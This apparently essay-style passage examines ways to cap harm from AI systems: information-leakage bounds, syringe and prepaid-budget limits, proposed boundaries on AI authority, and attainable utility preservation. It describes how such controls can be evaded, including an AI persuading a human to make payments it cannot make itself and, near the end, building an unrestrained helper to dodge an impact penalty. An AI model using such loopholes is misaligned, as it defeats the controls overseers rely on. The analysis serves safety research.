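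The bound compares the person's success with the best they could have done unaided, not with what they would have tried. Few people would risk prison for a one-in-a-thousand chance of successfully robbing a bank, but more might if a short message made success certain. *An Extension of the Adversarial Threat Model in Quantitative Information Flow* (2024) studies attackers who average their possible gains in unusual ways, and finds that a message can help some of them more than the usual bound allows. In one case covered by its formula, the factor is squared, so ten bits could multiply an attacker's average gain by about a million instead of 1,024.

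A limit on the rate of information is weaker than a limit on the total. A channel's capacity is the highest long-run rate at which it can reliably carry information. Moskowitz and Kang (1994) show in *Covert Channels* that even a channel with zero capacity can deliver a short, sensitive message.

### Harms that need many bits

Some harms do require a lot of information. *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement* distinguishes systems that a small, fixed amount of leaked information can compromise from systems that only a high, continuous rate of leakage can compromise. A thief needs model weights in bulk, for example.

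It is less clear how well a cap on outgoing data protects personal records, because it can limit the theft of complete records without limiting the theft of their most valuable part. Suppose an insurer stores one kilobyte on each of 100 million people, and its connection to the outside can send at most one gigabyte a month. A thief could take at most a million complete records a month, or 1% of them. But a nine-digit identity number takes only about 30 bits, so the numbers of all 100 million people would fit into 375 megabytes, less than half the monthly limit.

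A developer can calculate a cap on information only after deciding what a thief wants and how far the thief could shrink it. A thief can discard almost everything in a set of records, but not in a file of model weights.

### Money, materials and machines

Much of the harm that information causes has to pass through something physical or financial, which engineers can cap. Suppose software controls a hospital pump that gives a patient a painkiller. If the syringe holds less than a dangerous dose, the pump cannot give an overdose, even if the software has a bug, an attacker takes control of it or an AI model miscalculates. This applies Kletz's principle of minimizing the stock to a software-controlled machine. The cap fails if a nurse refills the syringe too soon or the patient is unusually sensitive.

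*Beyond Normal Accidents* (2026) counts substituting safer materials and decoupling parts of a system among the most effective safety measures. It argues that hazard analysis can prevent whole classes of accidents even when nobody can predict every scenario.

A prepaid budget can cap losses in a similar way. If a company gives an AI purchasing program a prepaid account with $1,000, the program can lose at most $1,000, and ten such programs with separate accounts can lose at most $10,000. These limits add as simply as capacitances do. The cap holds only if the account cannot borrow and the program cannot sign contracts on the company's behalf. It also covers only the company's own loss, since a program could spend $10 on a fraudulent website that costs other people far more.

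Shu and Wei propose boundaries of this kind for AI in general. AI systems would have no authority over irreversible decisions, no direct control of critical resources such as weapons, energy systems or capital accounts, and only limited power to expand their own abilities without outside approval. Their reason is that rare errors add up, as they do for a quantilizer. If each action has an independent one-in-a-million chance of contributing to an irreversible loss, a system that takes 10,000 actions a day has about a 1% chance of such an event each day and 97% over a year. Limiting what the actions can do is therefore more reliable than making each one slightly safer.

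Shu and Wei present a theorem that these boundaries keep final control with people, but it seems weaker than they suggest. It lets an AI system's power to expand itself grow at up to a fixed rate, so that power could eventually pass any limit unless reviewers set the rate to zero or take the gains back. The boundary on irreversible decisions also works only if somebody identifies those decisions. A million sales of $100 in shares may be hard to reverse, even if each one is easy to reverse.

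People can also do for an AI system what it is not allowed to do itself. A program with no access to a bank account can still persuade the account's owner to make a payment. Shu and Wei expect pressure to cut costs to turn human review into a formality, so the boundary would exist only on paper. A syringe too small to hold an overdose does not have this problem, so a physical cap is stronger where one is possible.

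### Looking for a general quantity

Shu and Wei propose "decision-energy density" as an AI counterpart to energy in a circuit. It is a system's decision rate multiplied by the average impact of its decisions and the number of places where they take effect. For a purchasing program that makes 100 orders an hour, worth $50 each, in a single company, it is $5,000 an hour. The name is misleading because, unlike energy, this quantity is not conserved. Copying the program to ten companies multiplies it by ten without reducing anything elsewhere. Calculating it also requires knowing the average impact of a decision, which is the hard part to measure.

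*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) starts from quantities that really are conserved. It defines intelligence by relating information processing to useful work, and claims that this gives a notion of safety that does not depend on how a system is built. Its main safety claim is that systems that process information at a sustained rate tend to preserve the internal structures that let them do so. If true, this would be a reason for concern about such systems, but it would not limit the harm they can do.

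Electricity is also conserved, and every computer needs it, but a harmful reply uses too little of it for a cap to work. If a 10-kilowatt server writes 5,000 tokens a second, each token takes 2 joules, so a reply of 1,000 tokens takes 2 kilojoules, about 1/25 of the energy stored in a phone battery. A limit on electricity low enough to prevent one harmful reply would also prevent all useful replies.

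Impact measures are a more direct attempt. They score how much an AI system changes the world, so that designers can discourage large changes without listing the harmful ones. In attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and two colleagues proposed in 2019, designers choose a set of extra goals besides the task. Before acting, the system estimates how well it could achieve each extra goal after the action, and how well if it did nothing. The differences, counted as positive whichever way they go, add up to a penalty:

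penalty = |Q₁(act) − Q₁(nothing)| + |Q₂(act) − Q₂(nothing)| + …

Here Q₁ is the system's estimate for the first extra goal, Q₂ for the second, and so on. The system then chooses the action with the highest value of

reward − λ × penalty

where λ is a number that sets how much the penalty counts.

Suppose a warehouse robot earns 10 points for fetching a box by a short route that knocks over a rack, and 9 points by a longer route. Knocking over the rack would cut its ability to stock shelves, one of the extra goals, from 8 to 0, a penalty of 8. The longer route has a penalty of 0.5. With λ = 1, the short route scores 2 and the longer one 8.5, so the robot takes the longer route without having been told that racks matter. Gains in ability count as well as losses, so the penalty also discourages the robot from collecting keys or passwords it doesn't need. In small simulated worlds, the method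 worked even when Turner and his colleagues generated the extra goals at random.

But the penalty lowers a route's score without setting a cap. With λ = 0.1, the short route scores 9.2 and the longer one 8.95, so the robot takes the short route and knocks over the rack. No experiment like the spark test can find the right λ, because a large enough reward outweighs the penalty at any fixed λ.

The method also has a known loophole. The penalty measures only what the system itself could achieve, so the system might build a helper that pursues the task without restraint. If the helper also keeps the system's abilities where they would have been had the system done nothing, the penalty stays small after that, whatever else the helper does. An energy limit has no such loophole, because a second circuit connected to the barrier still draws all its power through the same resistor.
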